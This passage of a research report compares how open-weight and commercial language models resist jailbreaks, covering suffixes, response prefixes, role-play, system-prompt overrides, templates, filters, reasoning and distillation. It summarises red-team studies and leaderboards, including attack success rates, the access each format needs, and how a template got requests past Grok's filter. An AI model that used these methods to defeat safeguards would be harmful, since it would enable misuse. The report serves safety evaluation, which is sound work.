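The safety ranking does not follow model size, and the evidence on architecture is unclear. The three safest models were all mixtures of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. However, the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which use the whole network for every token, were safer than several larger mixtures of experts, including Qwen3-235B-A22B.

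Comparisons between models of the same size and architecture are more informative. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B in April 2025 and a version specialised for reasoning in July. The later version's rate was 15 points lower with the suffix and 20 points lower with the response prefix. Since both models reasoned before answering, the improvement most likely came from a change in training.

Newer models are not always safer. Ministral 3 14B, from December 2025, did much better than Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. But Seed-OSS, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was more than a year old.

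Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps between model families reflect how much each company invests in safety. Cisco's earlier evaluation of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), gives a similar explanation for multi-turn attacks, whose success ranged from 25.86% to 92.78%. It describes Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 as focused on capability and Gemma 3 as oriented towards safety. This is plausible, but a company's priorities cannot explain its models' resistance to attack if they are inferred from that resistance. An independent measure of those priorities, such as the amount of safety data in training, would test the explanation better.

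Further training can also weaken a model's safety. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and DeepSeek used it to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller Qwen and Llama models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct lost much of its resistance to suffixes in the process, which Li and colleagues attribute to the mix of training data. If few of the examples contain refusals, the training does little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

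Distillation did not weaken every model against every format. The distilled Qwen3-8B was safer than the original with a suffix (9.04% versus 16.07%). With a response prefix, the two were about equally safe, though the distilled model's final answers were less safe (22.47% versus 17.81%). Qwen2.5-32B also became more resistant to suffixes, while Qwen2.5-14B hardly changed.

One possible reason is that the Qwen2.5 models were base models, so distillation had few refusals to remove, whereas Llama already had safety training. That would not explain Qwen3-8B, which Li and colleagues describe as instruction-tuned before distillation. Until someone can predict these effects, developers who distil a model need to repeat their safety tests in every format, because a test with suffixes alone would have suggested that distillation made Qwen3-8B safer.

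### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning protected gpt-oss-120b when Li and colleagues supplied the start of its response. With their stronger opening text, the model gave harmful responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests when it skipped its reasoning and 0% when it reasoned first. In their printed examples, models that reasoned first sometimes questioned the supplied text and returned to a refusal. Models that answered immediately were more likely to follow it. This protection disappears if an attacker can make the model skip its reasoning, as FAR.AI did with gpt-oss-120b.

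Reasoning can also make a model less safe when there is no supplied opening, as the SORRY-Bench rates for Qwen3 showed. Across the two request sets that include jailbreak techniques, reasoning generally made gpt-oss, Seed-OSS and GLM-4.5-Air safer, but it made openPangu and several Qwen3 models less safe.

The same Qwen3 models did benefit from reasoning when Li and colleagues supplied the start of the response. A likely explanation is that a model without reasoning can refuse a plain request in its first few words, so reasoning mainly adds opportunities to write something harmful. When the attacker has supplied those first words, reasoning gives the model another chance to refuse.

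The pattern has exceptions. The instruction-following version of Ministral 3 14B was consistently safer than its reasoning version. Li and colleagues did not see this in any of the other 12 families.

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models more broadly. They ran 35 tests on one pair of models from each of three families. The average attack success rate was 45.53% without reasoning and 42.51% with it, but this small difference hides large ones in both directions. Each cell gives the rate for the non-reasoning model, then for the reasoning model:

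| Attack type (number of tests) | DeepSeek | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published role-play prompts (17) | 26.0% → 26.2% | 26.1% → 31.3% | 59.6% → 65.9% |
| Instructions to override the system prompt (6) | 52.0% → 52.6% | 68.1% → 54.1% | 82.0% → 68.0% |
| Requests for malicious software (4) | 89.5% → 64.2% | 88.6% → 61.7% | 75.1% → 70.6% |
| Harmful web-page scripts (4) | 37.2% → 0.0% | 13.3% → 10.0% | 50.0% → 1.1% |
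| Harmful terminal codes (2) | 59.2% → 55.2% | 55.4% → 62.1% | 33.7% → 42.3% |
| Suffix (1) | 0.0% → 47.4% | 0.0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0.0% |
| Prompts from an automated attacker (1) | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |

The overall averages give role-play 17 times the weight of suffixes. If all seven attack types were weighted equally, the reasoning models would do slightly worse, at 45.1% against 44.4%. So the study does not show that reasoning makes models safer or less safe in general.

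The results for suffixes and the automated attacker come from one test each. The automated attacker's percentages match counts out of 27 responses per model. That is a small sample, but a change from one success to 22 is far too large to be chance.

The paired models also differ in more than reasoning. The Llama pair compares a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta with a 49-billion-parameter one from Nvidia, and the non-reasoning Qwen model specialises in code. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are more alike and have the same number of parameters. In that pair, reasoning was associated with a 78-point rise under the automated attacker and a 37-point fall on web-page scripts, so differences in size do not explain the mixed results.

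In 2026, a researcher tested one jailbreak template on 23 models from seven providers and found that the effect of reasoning can change between model generations. The researcher put 179 requests about weapons and cyber attacks into the template and sent them with reasoning off or minimal, then with reasoning on high where possible. An answer counted as a success only if the judge gave it a perfect score on StrongREJECT's scale.

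Reasoning cut the jailbreak success rate from 99.4% to 23.5% on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and from 20% to 0% on Kimi K3. At least 86% of K3's chains of thought identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful answers more detailed, but it made Gemini 3 and 3.1 models safer, though still vulnerable. Google may have changed its safety training between those generations to cover reasoning. Each result comes from a single run, but the 76-point drop on Kimi K2.5 is too large to be random variation.

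### The ability to follow a format

A format can fail because the model recognises the harm or because it cannot follow the prompt. Suppose u is the chance that a model understands a prompt well enough to answer it, and r is the chance that it refuses a harmful request it has understood. Then, roughly:

attack success rate = u × (1 − r)

Suppose an older model understands 10% of coded requests and refuses 20% of those, so attacks succeed 8% of the time. A newer model understands 95% and refuses 70% of those, so attacks succeed 28.5% of the time, even though it is much more likely to refuse a request it understands. If better safety training raises its refusal rate to 99%, attack success falls to about 1%. Greater ability can therefore make a model less safe until its safety training catches up.

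The earlier results for ciphers fit this account, as does GPT-3.5's apparent resistance to divided requests, which it often failed to decode.

Krishna and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for suffixes. The non-reasoning DeepSeek and Qwen models may have ignored the odd text after the request, while the reasoning models may have tried to interpret the whole prompt. This is a guess, because the study reports no test of how the models interpreted the prompt. It also doesn't by itself explain why Nvidia's reasoning model resisted the suffix completely.

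Ability can also help a model resist. Kimi K3 had to understand the prompt's purpose to identify the jailbreak template. The two effects may partly cancel out, which could be one reason size has no consistent effect on safety.

Two models that answer questions on a subject about equally well can differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests about it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a 2025 analysis from FAR.AI, GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions on hazardous chemistry correctly. GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests based on those questions, while o1 complied with less than 15%.

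Testing harmless requests in the same format gives an estimate of u, the share of requests the model understands. If a model answers 40% of coded harmless requests and the attack succeeds on 10% of coded harmful ones, the model probably refuses about three-quarters of the harmful requests it understands. This assumes that both sets are equally easy to decode and that the model does not refuse harmless requests because of the code.

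### Filters and interfaces

People who use a commercial service seldom interact with only the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) distinguishes safeguards inside the model (filtering its training data and training it further) from those around it (monitoring and access control). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring separately from the model's alignment. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that some monitors read a model's reasoning before it answers.

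Filters account for some of the differences in the 23-model test. The template succeeded almost every time on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which ran without external filters. Meta's newer Muse Spark 1.1 resisted it completely. Its service blocked 114 of the 179 requests when the model ran without reasoning and all 179 when it ran with reasoning, which suggests that Meta monitors the reasoning. The 65 requests that got through also failed, so the filter was not the only protection.

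The template failed every time on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The services for Opus and Sonnet blocked about half of the requests, while Haiku's service visibly blocked none. Unless that service uses a filter that returns an ordinary-looking refusal, Haiku's training was enough to resist the template.

A format can also get a request past a filter. The filter on some Grok services blocked 30% to 41% of the direct requests but none of the same requests when they were put in the template. Newer Grok models still refused most of what reached them, so an evaluator who looked only at the final success rate would have missed the filter's failure.

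The interface determines which formats an attacker can use at all. When Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its official interface, the three formats that defeated it needed different amounts of access:

| Format | What the attacker must be able to write | Attacker's time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak | The user's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | The user's message and the system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
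| Response prefix | The user's message, the system message and the start of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

An interface that accepted only user messages would have prevented two of these attacks, but not the quickest one. Any filters DeepSeek ran on its service did not stop the attacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers could still be useful to an attacker. Struppek and colleagues point out that DeepSeek cannot fix copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

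### Open weights and commercial services

Tests of downloaded models measure mainly what training achieved, while tests of commercial services also include the effects of filters. If a filter misses a share m of the harmful answers a model produces, the two rates are related by:

rate through the service = rate of the model alone × m

Suppose a closed model gives harmful answers to 20% of requests, and its output filter misses a tenth of those answers. An evaluator who tests the service will measure a rate of 2%. An open model with no filter and a rate of 5% will look less safe, although its training has made it give harmful answers only a quarter as often as the closed model does before filtering. The comparison correctly shows which one is easier for an attacker to misuse, but not which developer trained its model better.

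Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that deliberately makes this kind of comparison. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated attacker could do. This is sensible for estimating misuse, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out, but it is less informative about an open model that a company offers to customers behind its own filters.

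The Artificial Analysis index, launched on 1 December 2026, combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and gives refusals more weight. Four of its five evaluations are public sets, and the fifth tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, so it is of little use for judging how models handle borderline requests. Two models could get the same overall score when one is weak against adversarial prompts and the other refuses too many harmless ones, so anyone studying a particular format needs the separate results for each evaluation.

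*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. For prompt formats, the most useful comparison would be between results from the same prompts with the model's filters off and on. Outsiders usually cannot make this comparison with a closed model because they cannot switch the filters off.

### How far models differed in 2026

Differences between models were already large a year earlier. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 evaluation using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports attack success rates from 2% on Claude Opus 4 to 96% on a small Mistral model. Layered fiction succeeded on 86.0% of requests, compared with 33.8% for direct questions. The paper attributes the successful attacks to superficial filtering, but the rates alone cannot show whether the filters or the models'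 training failed.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. Its toolkit broke known jailbreaks into parts and automatically recombined them. The researchers then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable prompt, meaning one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. They found one for $24 on Grok 4.5 and for less than $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

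These costs depend on the toolkit, and a more skilled attacker might spend less. On some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of reusable prompts about tenfold. The comparison is still fairer than most because every model faced the same attacks, but it covers all the safeguards together, so it does not show how much of the difference between models came from training.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, covers many more models. Its tests of chemical and biological misuse put single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks to 54 models and report the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the results for three of the newest:

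| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even a 1.4% chance of success per attempt would give about a 50% chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts at equally hard requests. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that safeguards in these tests did weaken under sustained pressure. Each figure combines single-turn and multi-turn attacks, so readers cannot tell from it whether a model is much weaker in one format than the other.

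Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 challenge, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. Participants chose their own attacks, so the models did not all face the same prompts.

A model's ranking can change with the type of attack. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to instructions hidden in material an agent reads, but Gemini 4 Neon did worse than both GPT-6.2 models on chemical and biological misuse. Even among current models, then, resistance to one kind of attack doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so readers have a reason to check its methods.

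### One prompt, different weaknesses

When the same prompt works on two models, different parts of it may be responsible. In the 23-model test, the researcher removed one part of the template at a time and measured how far the success rate fell, with reasoning off or minimal. Removing the most important part lowered success by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the remaining template still worked 47% of the time. Removing another part made no noticeable difference on any model. Each of the other five mattered to at least one model, but not always the same one.

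This is more direct evidence than a comparison between families because the requests and the rest of the template stayed almost the same. But as with Red-Eval's scripted thoughts, the losses do not show what each part would do alone. The researcher did not repeat these tests on the newest models.

A repair that works on one model may not work on another. If one model fails because it accepts a false premise and another because it follows rules about the form of its answer, training both to reject false premises may fix only the first.

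Results broken down by prompt format help developers decide what to fix. The results in Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent system cards can show which formats became more or less effective between a company's models. They are less useful for comparing companies, because each company chooses its own requests, attacks and judge.

Conley and Chang propose using such results to decide whether a model is ready for release. A company would hold back a new version if it did worse against any of the three most successful attack procedures, even if its average had improved.
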